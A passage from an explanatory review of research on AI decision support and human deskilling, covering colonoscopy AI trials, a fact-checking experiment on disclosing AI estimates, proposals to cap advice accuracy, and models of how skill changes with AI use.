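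Experienced doctors in Norway, however, found no more polyps with AI than without it. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* reports a randomised trial in centres that already had high detection rates. AI did not significantly raise the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, and most of the additional adenomas were tiny, but it did help junior doctors. Switching the AI off is therefore likely to lower detection least for experienced doctors and most for trainees, who also have the most to gain from practice.

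### Keeping the benefit and the practice

Most proposals involve scheduling some work without AI, as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators in 1983. Van de Sande and colleagues call for "AI-off practice" in routine work or in simulation. According to The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies*, Omer Ahmad of University College London also recommends regular sessions without AI and monitoring performance. No trial has yet shown that such sessions preserve skill. Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

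If AI adds 4 percentage points to the detection rate and a hospital switches it off for one session in five, the overall rate falls by 0.8 points. Eight fewer patients in every 1,000 would have an adenoma found, and most of the missed growths would probably be small. The hospital could miss fewer by leaving the AI on for patients at higher risk. In the trial at high-detection centres, AI raised detection by 7.9 points among patients whose stool test had found blood, although that analysis was exploratory.

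The Polish study suggests that switching off the AI may not be enough. Its doctors worked without AI in 648 of 1,382 examinations, far more than one in five, and detection fell in those examinations. If the AI caused the fall, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. A practice session may need something more, such as a second doctor watching or a review of what the first one missed.

Another option is to have the doctor read the image first and then show the AI's marks before any decision is final. The doctor still does the search, and the patient still benefits from the AI. This is simple with still images, although it would lose some of the time that AI saved the Swedish radiologists. It is harder in a live colonoscopy because the camera keeps moving. The software could hold back its marks while the doctor inspects a stretch of bowel and then show anything the doctor passed over, but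 going back to look would lengthen the examination. Answering first did not help people learn more about nutrition, but it might still keep an existing skill in use. None of the colonoscopy studies tested this approach.

Training on past cases puts no patient at risk. The true diagnosis is already known, so doctors can get accurate feedback immediately, and the AI's marks can appear after they have answered. A training set can also contain far more disease than ordinary work. In the Swedish trial, fewer than 1 woman in 100 had cancer, so a radiologist would have to read images from about 2,000 women to see 15 cancers, the number in the lung-scan test. The lung experiments suggest that even ten well-chosen cases can improve a novice's judgement, though nobody has shown the same for an expert trying to keep a skill.

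Recordings of past cases would also help departments monitor doctors' skill. If every doctor reads the same recordings with the AI off, differences between patients don't affect the comparison, and a department can include enough polyps to make each doctor's score informative. However, a recording tests only whether the doctor notices what is on the screen. Testing how well they steer the camera and expose the whole lining still requires a simulator or a patient.

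## How much of the AI's estimate to show: a fact-checking experiment

A hospital that switches off its polyp detector so that doctors can practise will miss some growths. How much accuracy it loses depends on what doctors would have done with the AI's marks. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky developed a way to calculate this loss for any rule about showing an AI's estimate, and tested it on people who were checking facts.

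### Predicting accuracy from one curve

The method starts with the AI's estimate, $x$, of the chance that a statement is true. The estimate has to be calibrated, so that, for example, 70 percent of the statements scored 0.7 are true. If the AI decides alone, it calls a statement true when $x$ is above 0.5 and false when $x$ is below 0.5, so it is right with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$.

$V(x)$ is the probability that a person who sees a given estimate then decides correctly. It does not show whether they looked the statement up, copied the AI or ignored it.

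Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI gives half of a batch of statements a 0.5 chance of being true and the other half a 0.9 chance. People who see these scores judge 60 percent of the first half correctly and 82 percent of the second, or 71 percent overall. A vaguer system could tell them only that each statement has a 0.7 chance of being true, which is correct on average. If people who see 0.7 are right 68 percent of the time, the vaguer system lowers accuracy by three points. But if people stop checking when they see 0.9 and keep checking when they see 0.7, their accuracy at 0.7, $V(0.7)$, might be 74 percent, and the vaguer system would raise accuracy by three points.

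Exact estimates win in the first version because $V$ is convex, meaning that the curve bends upwards. For any two estimates $x_1$ and $x_2$, and any share $w$ of cases with the first,

$$V\bigl(w x_1 + (1-w)x_2\bigr) \le w\,V(x_1) + (1-w)\,V(x_2)$$

The left side is people's accuracy when they see only the average, and the right side is their accuracy when they see each estimate. If this holds across the whole range, no way of blurring the estimates can make people more accurate than showing them in full.

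The designer can also let the AI make some decisions alone. In the example, the AI alone would be right about 90 percent of the statements it scores at 0.9, while people who see that score get only 82 percent right, so the AI should decide those if the goal is accuracy. At 0.5 the AI is guessing, so people should decide. Dividing the decisions this way gets 75 percent right overall. Automation helps only because real people sometimes overrule the AI when they shouldn't. A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy its estimate.

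The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the number they see. Someone who sees 0.7 should do equally well whether the AI scored every statement at 0.7 or scored half at 0.5 and half at 0.9. If this assumption holds, researchers can measure $V$ once, while showing every estimate, and use it to predict accuracy under any other disclosure policy.

### Five policies for the same statements

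In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 American adults to judge 30 statements each. The statements came from a database built from Wikipedia, and 65 percent were true. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had no web access. Participants saw its estimate and a link to a Google search, then gave their own estimate on a slider. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, had a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy, and learnt after each statement whether it was true.

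People got 73.5 percent right and the AI alone would have got 73.3 percent, but the gap between them varied widely with the AI's estimate. When the AI's estimate was 0.5, people were right 62 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They did worse than the AI when its estimate was below 0.33 or above 0.69. The measured curve was close to convex, and a statistical test found no evidence against convexity (p = 0.96).

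The researchers used this curve to choose five policies and predict how each would perform. In September 2024, each new participant judged 40 statements, eight under each policy.

| Policy | What people saw | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure with automation | The exact estimate, for statements between 0.33 and 0.69 | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| No disclosure with automation | Only that 57% of their statements were true, for statements between 0.40 and 0.67 | 74.8% | 74.7% |
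| Stoplight, no automation | One of three values (0.24, 0.57 or 0.81) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Full disclosure, no automation | The exact estimate for every statement | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| No disclosure, no automation | Only that 65% of all statements were true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Under the two policies with automation, the AI decided the remaining statements alone. The stoplight policy works like a red, yellow and green signal, but participants saw numbers instead of colours.

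When people made every decision, hiding the AI's estimates lowered their accuracy by about 3.5 points, but reducing the estimates to three levels did not detectably lower it. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, hiding its estimates for the rest lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). $V$ is nearly flat in the middle range of estimates, so it makes little difference to someone whether a statement has a 45 or a 60 percent chance of being true.

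Withholding estimates for uncertain cases made people practise without help, but only on those cases, and they practised much less. They spent 64 percent less time on the task than when they saw every estimate and made every decision, because the AI decided so many of the statements itself.

All five predictions were within 1.6 points of the results. The largest miss was for people who decided every statement without seeing any estimates. They did better than the curve implied. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because statements that are easy for the AI also tend to be easy for people. The method's main assumption is therefore not exactly true, but the error was too small to change which policies did best.

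### Less effort, and too much faith in their own information

Showing the estimates reduced people's effort. The time they spent on each statement fell from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds, and the share of statements for which they consulted an outside source fell from 69 to 63 percent. Most of the reduction came when the AI was confident. People spent seven seconds less per statement when its estimate was above 0.75, but only one second less when it was between 0.25 and 0.75.

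The lost effort hardly affected how often people would have been right from their own information alone. The researchers estimated that seeing the AI's estimates lowered this rate by 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The drop was 2.7 points for statements the AI was confident were false.

People lost more accuracy by overrating what they knew than by giving the AI too little weight. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 percent were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16 percent were false. To find out why people overruled the AI too often, Agarwal and colleagues used the answers of people who saw no AI estimate to measure how reliable people's own information was, then compared that with the weight people gave their own information when they did see an estimate. Correcting overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the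 underweighting of the AI would have added only 0.1.

The researchers had not originally planned this analysis, which assumes that everyone combines the two sources of information in the same way. They cite an earlier study that found the reverse in radiologists, who judged their own information well but gave the AI too little weight. Professionals may know their own abilities better than amateurs do. Seeing the right answer after every statement for an hour did not correct the fact-checkers' overconfidence.

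### The same calculation with a 2026 model

Because the method separates people's responses from the AI's estimates, the researchers could replace GPT-4o with a newer model without recruiting more participants. They collected estimates for 5,000 of the statements using GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web search on. They then combined these estimates with the 2024 curve for $V$.

GPT-5.6 Sol alone classified 86.4 percent of the statements correctly. The best division of work would give people 13.9 percent of the statements and raise accuracy by only 0.4 points. With GPT-4o, the best division gave people 45.5 percent of the statements and raised accuracy by 2.3 points. If people saw all of GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates and made every decision themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0 percent. Requiring a human decision with GPT-4o would have been slightly more accurate than using that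 model alone.

The calculation assumes that people respond to a score of 0.9 in the same way whichever model produced it. They might trust a newer model more and overrule it less, which would reduce the loss. But the 2024 participants could search the web and GPT-4o could not, so they could find evidence it lacked. People would find less to add to a model that has already searched the web, so their contribution may be even smaller than calculated. The model's true accuracy is also probably higher than measured. When the researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors, they traced 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

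### When a less accurate AI keeps people working

Other experiments have found that people decide better when they see less, or when the AI is worse. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each review 44 applications for a programming job that needed strong mathematics. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so each decision had a right answer. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others had an AI that was right 75, 85 or 100 percent of the time, and they knew how accurate it was.

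Recruiters with the 75 percent AI spent longer on each application than those with the 85 percent AI, and their judgements were somewhat better. The difference in judgement was significant on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but not when Dell'Acqua counted only right and wrong decisions. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

Both groups did better than recruiters without AI. In a popular retelling quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), the writer Ethan Mollick wrongly says that recruiters with the good AI did worse than those with none.

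The experiment varied the AI's quality, not how much of its output recruiters saw, but a less accurate AI is similar to one with blurred estimates. Dell'Acqua also gives a simple model in which blurring helps. A recruiter can either follow the AI or study the application, which takes a fixed amount of effort and always reveals the right answer. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 and the effort of studying subtracts 0.2. A recruiter who sees an estimate of 0.5 will study the application and get it right. One who sees 0.9 will follow the AI, because that is worth 0.9 and studying is worth only 0.8. That recruiter will be wrong one time in ten. If half the applications score 0.5 and half 0.9, recruiters will be right 95 percent of the time. If they see only the average, 0.7, they will study every application and always be right.

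In this model $V$ is not convex, because it drops suddenly at the point where people stop working. The fact-checkers' curve had no such drop, probably because their effort achieved much less than in the model. Even when they could search the web, they were right only 62 percent of the time when the AI was unsure. Hiding information to make people work harder can help only if they usually find the answer by doing the extra work.

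The number of possible answers may also matter. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) prove in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that advice never lowers the quality of a rational person's final decision when there are only two possible states of the world, such as a statement being true or false, but that it can when there are three or more. For example, if a patient may have a mild condition, a severe one, or one that treatment would make worse, advice can make a doctor confident enough to skip a test that would have improved the decision.

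This appears to contradict Dell'Acqua, whose model has only two states, good candidate or bad, but the two models treat the effort of checking differently. Chen and colleagues assume that resolving the remaining doubt takes less effort as a person gets closer to certainty. In Dell'Acqua's model, checking takes the recruiter the same effort however sure they already are, which is probably closer to what reading a whole application is like. Medical diagnosis can involve checks that take a fixed amount of effort, as well as many possible conditions, so full disclosure is less safe there than in fact-checking.

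### When a yes or no makes people follow the AI

Showing less can also help for the opposite reason, by making people defer to the AI more. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 149 loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to approve or deny 50 loan applications. They saw ten applications with no AI and ten with the AI's full estimate of the chance of repayment. For the other thirty, they saw only whether the estimate was above a threshold of 30, 50 or 70 percent.

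With the yes-or-no signal set at a 50 percent threshold, specialists made the right decision 74 percent of the time. That was four points better than with the full estimate and six points better than with no AI. They also decided about 7 percent faster than with the full estimate. Specialists did no better with thresholds of 30 or 70 percent than with no AI, so the signal's simplicity alone does not explain the gain.

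Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute this to how the signal groups cases. Specialists gave too much weight to their own reading of an application, and often denied a loan when the AI put the chance of repayment at 55 percent. A "yes" covers every estimate from 50 to 100 percent, so it is a stronger recommendation than 55 percent, and more specialists followed it.

Following the AI was right for the specialists, because they had no information that it lacked. It had used everything in the application and would have been right 82 percent of the time on its own. The fact-checkers could look things up, so they were sometimes right to overrule the AI, and a coarse signal gave them no advantage over the exact estimate. The wording may also have contributed to the difference, since a "yes" is close to a recommendation, while the fact-checkers saw only probabilities.

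A yes-or-no signal is therefore a second-best design for organisations that must have a human make the decision, for legal or other reasons. It also seems a poor way to protect skill, because it worked by getting specialists to rely less on their own judgement. The experiment did not test how well they performed afterwards without the signal.

### Choosing the cases to advise on

The fact-checking policies selected what to show before the person had answered. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) had people answer first, and a program then determined whether to show them advice. They gave 1,096 online workers descriptions of 50 criminal defendants and asked how likely each defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. The program, trained on 6,250 predictions by other people, predicted whether the person's answer or an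 algorithm's estimate was closer to the truth. It showed the algorithm's estimate only when it predicted that doing so would help, and the person could then revise their answer.

The table shows the average score for people's final answers. The score is one minus the squared error, so a perfect score is 1. The last column shows the average score for their first answers, which they gave before seeing any advice on that defendant.

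| When people saw the advice | Share of cases with advice | Final score | First answers at least as accurate as the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0.719 | 52% |
| Always | 100% | 0.770 | 58% |
| At random | 25% | 0.755 | 57% |
| When the program expected it to help | 37% | 0.781 | 62% |
| When it really was closer to the truth | 39% | 0.825 | 61% |

Selective advice beat constant advice and brought people close to the algorithm's own score of 0.80. The last row is an upper limit, not a usable design, because it required knowing the outcomes in advance. People also followed advice more when it was rarer. On average, they moved 81 percent of the way towards the algorithm's estimate when advice was selective and 32 percent when it was constant. Part of that difference may come from the wording, because the selective system told people that their answer was probably wrong. But people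 who got advice at random were not told this, and those who happened to see it less often also followed it more.

The first answers offer some evidence about skill. They were best with selective advice, which was also the only usable design under which they improved over the session. When measured against what defendants really did, first answers under selective advice were better than those of people who never had advice, but they did not improve consistently over the session. Noti and Chen did not give a final test without advice.

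Constant advice also taught people to avoid estimates of zero risk, which the algorithm never gave. People without advice estimated zero in 10.5 percent of cases, and those estimates were more accurate than their others. The share fell to 2 percent among people who always saw the advice but stayed at 11 percent among those given selective advice. This is a small example of the mis-skilling that Greengrass lists.

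Agarwal and colleagues left out systems that ask for the person's answer first, partly because people might exaggerate to influence the result. To estimate how much such a system could gain, they calculated the best possible classification from people's answers and the AI's estimates combined. It reached 75.3 percent, barely above the 74.9 percent for full disclosure with automation. Where people must make every decision, there was about two points more to gain, so asking first is more promising in courts than in automated fact-checking.

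Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, a paper from September 2026, give a general rule for choosing which cases to advise on. For each kind of case $c$, they define the value of information as

$$\text{VoI}(c) = r_0(c) - r_1(c)$$

where $r_0$ is people's error rate without the advice and $r_1$ is their error rate with it. If people misjudge 30 percent of a certain kind of email without advice and 20 percent with it (invented figures), the value is 10 points. The best policy shows advice where this value is positive, starting with the highest values if the designer can afford to advise on only some cases. Showing everything is best only when advice never does harm and the designer has no limit on how much to show.

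A person can't judge the same case for the first time both with and without advice, so Giacchetta and colleagues use different people to estimate each error rate. A bad estimate can lead to a policy that is worse than never showing advice. In their two user studies, the learned policy did better than, or about as well as, letting people choose when to see advice, depending on the task. They suspect that people follow advice less when it appears automatically than when they have asked for it. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, also consider the time experts spend on advice that contradicts them. They would withhold advice when that burden exceeds the expected benefit, and they tested this in simulations.

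In the fact-checking experiment, the stoplight signal helped most in the "probably false" group, where accuracy rose from 61 percent without estimates to 73 percent with the signal. Accuracy rose from 74 to 78 percent in the "probably true" group and stayed at about 64 percent in the uncertain group. As a rough guide, if people have to decide every case, a designer who wants them to practise unaided would lose the least accuracy by withholding the AI's estimate where it is uncertain, as Buçinca and colleagues also suggested.

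### A curve that can move

These calculations assess the decisions people make today. Agarwal and colleagues measured $V$ in sessions that typically lasted 44 minutes, and they treat it as fixed when they compare policies or replace the AI. If fact-checkers spent a year leaving the clear cases to an AI and became worse at finding and weighing evidence, $V$ would fall, but the method would not include that fall when evaluating the policy that caused it.

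Measuring $V$ again would not solve the problem. Suppose people's accuracy on uncertain statements fell from about 62 percent to 55 percent. They would then beat the AI only when its estimate was between 0.45 and 0.55, and a designer following the method would automate almost everything else. People would practise even less, and $V$ might fall further, even though each new policy would be the most accurate one available for people's skills at the time.

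The designer can include goals other than accuracy, such as effort, as long as they depend only on the estimate a person sees. A person's skill a year from now depends on all the cases they have worked through by then, so including it requires a model of how practice changes skill, which the next section discusses.

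## A proposal to limit the accuracy of advice, and models of skill over time

The method in the fact-checking study takes people's skill as given. Other researchers have modeled skill as changing with practice. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) conclude that regulators might have to deliberately make AI advice less accurate. They argue that very accurate personal advice can leave everyone worse off in the long run, because people who no longer have to work things out also stop adding to what others know.

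### How better advice could make everyone worse off

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a good decision needs both general and context-specific knowledge. General knowledge applies to many cases, such as how pneumonia develops and which drugs treat it. Context-specific knowledge concerns one case, such as how fast this child is breathing. They assume that context-specific knowledge is worthless on its own, since a doctor who has counted 48 breaths a minute can't use the number without knowing what it implies.

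Effort produces both general and context-specific knowledge. A doctor who puzzles over a child's unusual cough learns about that child and also learns something that could help other doctors. The doctor benefits from getting this case right, but nearly all the benefit of the general lesson goes to other people, so it doesn't affect how hard the doctor works. The AI supplies only context-specific advice, which is what people were working for, so they put in less effort. Their decisions improve at first, but the community learns less.

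General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear. If $X_t$ is the stock of shared knowledge that one generation of decision-makers inherits, the next generation inherits

$$X_{t+1} = \left[\Sigma^2 + \frac{1}{X_t + k\,e_t}\right]^{-1}$$

where $e_t$ is each person's effort, $k$ is how much a unit of effort adds once the community has pooled it, and $\Sigma^2$ is how fast knowledge ages. Suppose that $\Sigma^2$ is 0.25 and the stock is 1 (invented figures). The community then has to add about 0.33 to keep the stock at 1. If advice cuts its contribution to 0.20, the stock falls to 0.92. Studying a case pays off less for people who know less to begin with, so the next generation works less too.

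More accurate advice improves each decision directly, but by smaller and smaller amounts. The model measures accuracy as precision, the inverse of the variance of the AI's errors, and counts a prediction as right if it falls within a fixed margin. Raising precision from 1 to 4 lifts the chance that a prediction is right from 68 to 95 percent, but going from 4 to 9 adds only about four points. Meanwhile the shared stock keeps shrinking, and each loss does more damage when little is left. Under a technical condition, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to some level and then falls.

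How far general knowledge falls depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which people change their effort when its payoff changes by 1 percent. If the elasticity is below 4, a community's general knowledge shrinks but settles at a positive level. If it is above 4, there is a tipping point, and a community whose general knowledge drops below it loses all of it over time. If the AI is accurate enough, this "knowledge collapse" happens no matter how much the community knew at the start.

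### A moratorium, then a cap

Acemoglu and colleagues derive a two-phase policy for the case where effort is highly elastic. A regulator first suppresses the AI's personal recommendations entirely, so that people work unaided and rebuild the shared stock of knowledge. The regulator then allows the recommendations again but adds random noise to cap their accuracy at the level that maximizes welfare. The first phase is unnecessary if shared knowledge is still plentiful, as is the cap if the AI is already less accurate than that level. If too little knowledge remains, even full suppression cannot restore it.

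The proof that this policy is best does not include the welfare lost during the moratorium. Acemoglu and colleagues compare policies by their average welfare over an infinite future, and no finite period affects that average, so the result would be the same even if patients went without good advice for ten years.

The case for a cap also depends on how strongly effort responds to its payoff. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that the paper never estimates this elasticity. At an elasticity of 4, which is high, people would cut their effort by about a third if its payoff fell by 10 percent. In the fact-checking experiment, seeing the AI's estimates reduced the time people spent by only about 8 percent, although nobody knows how much the payoff to their effort had fallen. MIT's Stone Center, which published the paper, expects learning to be "sticky"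 in professions with mandatory training, so AI would erode collective knowledge there without eliminating it.

People may also respond in ways the model leaves out. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that people might spend the effort they save on harder problems, which could add more to shared knowledge than the routine ones did. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is identical and that generations never overlap, so no older person is around to pass anything on.

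The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study in which the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. They caution that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis. But an answer in a private chat reaches other programmers only if someone passes it on or a later AI learns from it, so the move could still reduce what people share.

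The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. This is already untrue in mathematics, where AI systems find new proofs that a computer can check. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to include AI-generated knowledge. General knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate personal advice still lowers it. In another extension, AI helps people pool what they know, and the best level of accuracy remains finite unless this benefit grows very quickly. Medicine probably lies between the basic model and mathematics, because an AI can propose a treatment but someone still has to try it on patients.

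Kallel and El Louadi consider the cap politically infeasible, and the model helps explain why. More accurate advice improves each user's decisions today, so nobody has a reason to choose a less accurate version. A hospital that did so would harm its own patients for the sake of doctors elsewhere. Users could also turn to a system from a country without the cap.

A regulator would also need to know where to set the cap. For very large communities with highly elastic effort, the paper's formulas put the best cap at more than 80 percent of the precision that causes collapse. A cap set 25 percent too high would therefore allow advice precise enough to cause collapse.

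The model is a stronger argument for protecting shared knowledge than for making advice less accurate. Acemoglu and colleagues find that pooling human knowledge more effectively always raises welfare, however accurate the AI is, and Kallel and El Louadi prefer that remedy. The kind of AI that does the pooling may also matter. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find that replacing specialised systems with a single global one worsens learning about at least one topic.

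### When holding advice back pays off

A hospital or firm can protect its staff's skill without adding noise to the AI's advice, by withholding the advice in some cases and giving it in full in the rest. Whether this is worthwhile depends largely on how often staff will have to work without the AI's help, for example during an outage or in a case it can't handle.

Suppose advice is right 90 percent of the time and people always follow it (all the figures here are invented). If the system always shows its advice, people's unaided accuracy falls from 80 to 60 percent. If it holds advice back in a fifth of cases, their unaided accuracy stays at 80 percent. The table shows overall accuracy under each policy, and what changes if the advice is right 98 percent of the time.

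| Cases in which people must act alone | 90% advice, always shown | 90% advice, held back in a fifth | 98% advice, always shown | 98% advice, held back in a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.5% | 87.6% | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| 10% | 87.0% | 87.2% | 94.2% | 93.0% |
| 20% | 84.0% | 86.4% | 90.4% | 91.5% |

Holding back loses accuracy whenever the AI was available and gains accuracy whenever it wasn't. If $a$ is the accuracy of the advice, $s$ is people's unaided accuracy with practice, $s'$ is their unaided accuracy without it and $h$ is the share of cases held back, then holding back wins if people must act alone in more than a share

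$$q^* = \frac{h\,(a-s)}{h\,(a-s) + (s-s')}$$

of cases. With 90 percent advice this is 0.02/0.22, or about 9 percent. With 98 percent advice it is 0.036/0.236, or about 15 percent. Even perfect advice raises it only to about 17 percent. Better advice therefore weakens the case for holding back, mostly because each withheld answer would have been worth more.

The threshold is more sensitive to other assumptions. If a mistake does five times as much harm when people work without the AI, perhaps because the AI tends to fail in emergencies, the threshold drops from 9 percent to about 2 percent. If practice in a fifth of cases keeps skill at only 70 percent, the threshold rises to about 29 percent. The Polish colonoscopy results make this second case a realistic worry. The designer can lower the threshold by holding back only the advice that adds least.

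### An adviser that teaches

The example treats practice as the only way to keep a skill, but an adviser can also choose what people learn from. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) models an algorithm that selects which tests a doctor sees, while the doctor interprets the results and estimates the patient's risk.

In their example, three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in predicting the risk. The doctor believes the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15, and so misjudges the most informative test the most. Each test the doctor sees adds the squared error in the doctor's weight to the overall error, and each test left out adds the square of its true weight. For the first patient, the error is lowest when the algorithm leaves out the most informative test, at 0.0925 compared with 0.2525 when it shows all three.

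Suppose that the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. After the first patient, showing all three tests gives no error, while leaving out the most informative one still gives an error of 0.09 per patient. Over three patients, the total error is 0.2525 for showing everything and 0.2725 for leaving out the most informative test, so teaching the doctor results in less total error by the third patient.

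Teaching is worthwhile only if the algorithm gives each patient more than 0.64 times the weight it gives the one before. Noti and colleagues prove that the algorithm chooses more informative tests when it gives later patients more weight or when its user learns faster. They also prove that no strategy beats choosing one set of tests and keeping to it. In their model, starting with familiar tests and moving on to better ones later only delays the learning.

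This depends on the algorithm having accurate information about what the doctor believes and how quickly the doctor learns. It also depends on the doctor finding out what happened to each patient, and doctors often don't.

### Who decides how much practice people get

In organisations, the person who sets a worker's AI use may not be around when the worker's skill runs out. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model this with an equation for skill,

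$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \kappa\,\bigl[\bar{S}(1-u) - S\bigr]$$

where $S$ is the worker's skill, $\bar{S}$ is the most they could reach, $u$ is how heavily they use AI, from 0 to 1, and $\kappa$ is the speed of learning and forgetting. An analyst who uses AI for half of the work ends up with half of their potential skill.

With one set of illustrative values, a manager who expects to stay three years sets AI use at 0.26, and the worker's skill settles at 75 percent of its potential. A worker planning a ten-year career would choose 0.14 and keep 86 percent. Each choice makes sense for the person's own time horizon, because the manager sees the gain in output and leaves before most of the loss. Caosun and Aral call it an augmentation trap when the worker ends up worse off over a lifetime than without the AI. The trap can also arise when a worker values the skill for reasons the firm ignores, such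 as being able to get another job.

Managers can't detect the trap from output alone, because output rises at first whether or not the long-run effect is good. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) applies the same argument to whole organisations, where the wage bill falls in every version of the model. To find out whether the long-run effect is good, an employer would have to test how well people work without AI.

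In Caosun and Aral's equation, using AI only replaces practice, so people can't learn from it. The trainees who learnt from marked lung scans show that this isn't always true. The model therefore fits tools that do the work better than it fits tools that teach.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) examines a firm that has its own reasons to preserve skill. At Google, where AI generates about three-quarters of new code, an engineer still has to take over when the code is wrong or the assistant is down. Singh and colleagues distinguish an AI's capability (how good its work is when it functions) from its reliability (how often it functions). In the example above, the 90 or 98 percent is capability, and reliability largely determines how often people act alone. Improving capability may call for a different policy than improving reliability.

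In this model, if workers can't leave, the firm gives the most practice to its least skilled workers. They are furthest behind the AI, so they gain the most skill from the same amount of practice. If workers can leave and all firms pay about the same, jobs that build skill also attract staff. The firm may then give the most practice to its most skilled workers, because extra skill would be worth the most to them elsewhere. A company could have a business reason to preserve skill and still leave its novices dependent on the AI.

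### How small differences grow

Workers who choose how much to use AI can also lose a skill. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) assumes that people delegate more tasks to an AI when it does better than they do, and fewer when it does worse. In the model, delegating lowers their skill, which makes the AI look even better by comparison. The model has two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation.

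With the model's default settings, the outcome for someone exactly as skilled as the AI depends on whether they start by delegating more or less than a third of their tasks. This threshold is lower for less skilled people, so novices are at greater risk. A better AI lowers the threshold for everyone and lengthens the period in which delegating seems to be working. Real people would rarely reach either extreme, and Huang and Vishnoi offer the model as a guide to the pattern, without fitting it to data. The model suggests that holding advice back would help most early, before the habit forms.

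It may take a much larger change to end reliance on AI than to start it. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) simulates a population in which fully skilled work without AI is worth 1. People switch to AI in large numbers when its benefit rises above about 0.93, but they switch back only when it falls below about 0.33, because by then most have lost the skill to work alone.

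Caosun and Aral prove that workers who choose their own AI use never fall into the trap, but their proof assumes that resisting temptation takes no effort. In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, Fudenberg and Levine (2026) assume that it does take effort, and more of it when the immediate reward is larger. A researcher who never uses the AI may still tire of resisting it and give up a demanding project for an easier one. This fits the chess students, who kept pressing a button they knew was bad for them. But in Fudenberg and Levine's model, AI can also make staying unskilled so unappealing that a patient person decides to build the skill.

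*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) suggests remedial training and "usage frictions" that would make the AI slightly harder to use. None of these models compares specific frictions, and in the experiments a delay or a points penalty often did not improve learning.

### Proximal State Nudging, an algorithm tested on people

In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built a system that weighs learning against immediate performance and tested it with human learners. It shares control of a car in a driving simulator, so it helps by steering rather than by giving advice. Standard shared-control systems blend the learner's actions with an expert program's, which keeps the car on the road but may leave learners unable to tell which corrections were their own.

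For each situation $s$, the algorithm estimates how much a learner could gain from help:

$$\phi(s) = \text{expected score with help} - \text{expected score without help}$$

The difference is small when the situation is easy or so hard that help has no effect. The algorithm treats a large difference as a sign that the learner is ready to learn there, an idea from educational psychology. It then looks a few moves ahead, compares possible paths and takes the first step of the one with the best weighted mix of learning value and driving performance. It gives less help in situations with more learning value. For example, a student racing driver may take a corner well from the ideal line but struggle after drifting wide. The system would nudge the car wide more often and leave more of the recovery to the student.

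Srivastava and colleagues tested it in two studies, one on racing and one on parallel parking, with 60 people in all. Unaided skill improved up to seven times as much as it did with standard blended help, and people had 50 percent fewer collisions than those who practised without AI. The sevenfold figure is relative to blended help, so it doesn't show that people learnt more than they would have by practising alone. Even a small gain could produce a large ratio if blended help taught almost nothing. Still, the studies are evidence that a designer can avoid some of the trade-off between safety and learning.

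The method also conflicts with the usual advice for keeping decisions accurate, which is to withhold help where it adds least. This algorithm reduces help where it adds most, because that is where people learn. That is safe in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody, but in a clinic it would leave doctors without the AI's help in the cases where it matters most, so the method should be used for training on past cases instead.

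### Which skills to keep

Designs that hold advice back are all based on the assumption that the skill is worth keeping even though an AI is better at it. One reason to keep the skill is that the AI may fail. As the threshold example shows, the strength of this reason depends on how often people must act alone. The reason weakens as systems become more reliable, unless the rare failures are also the most serious.

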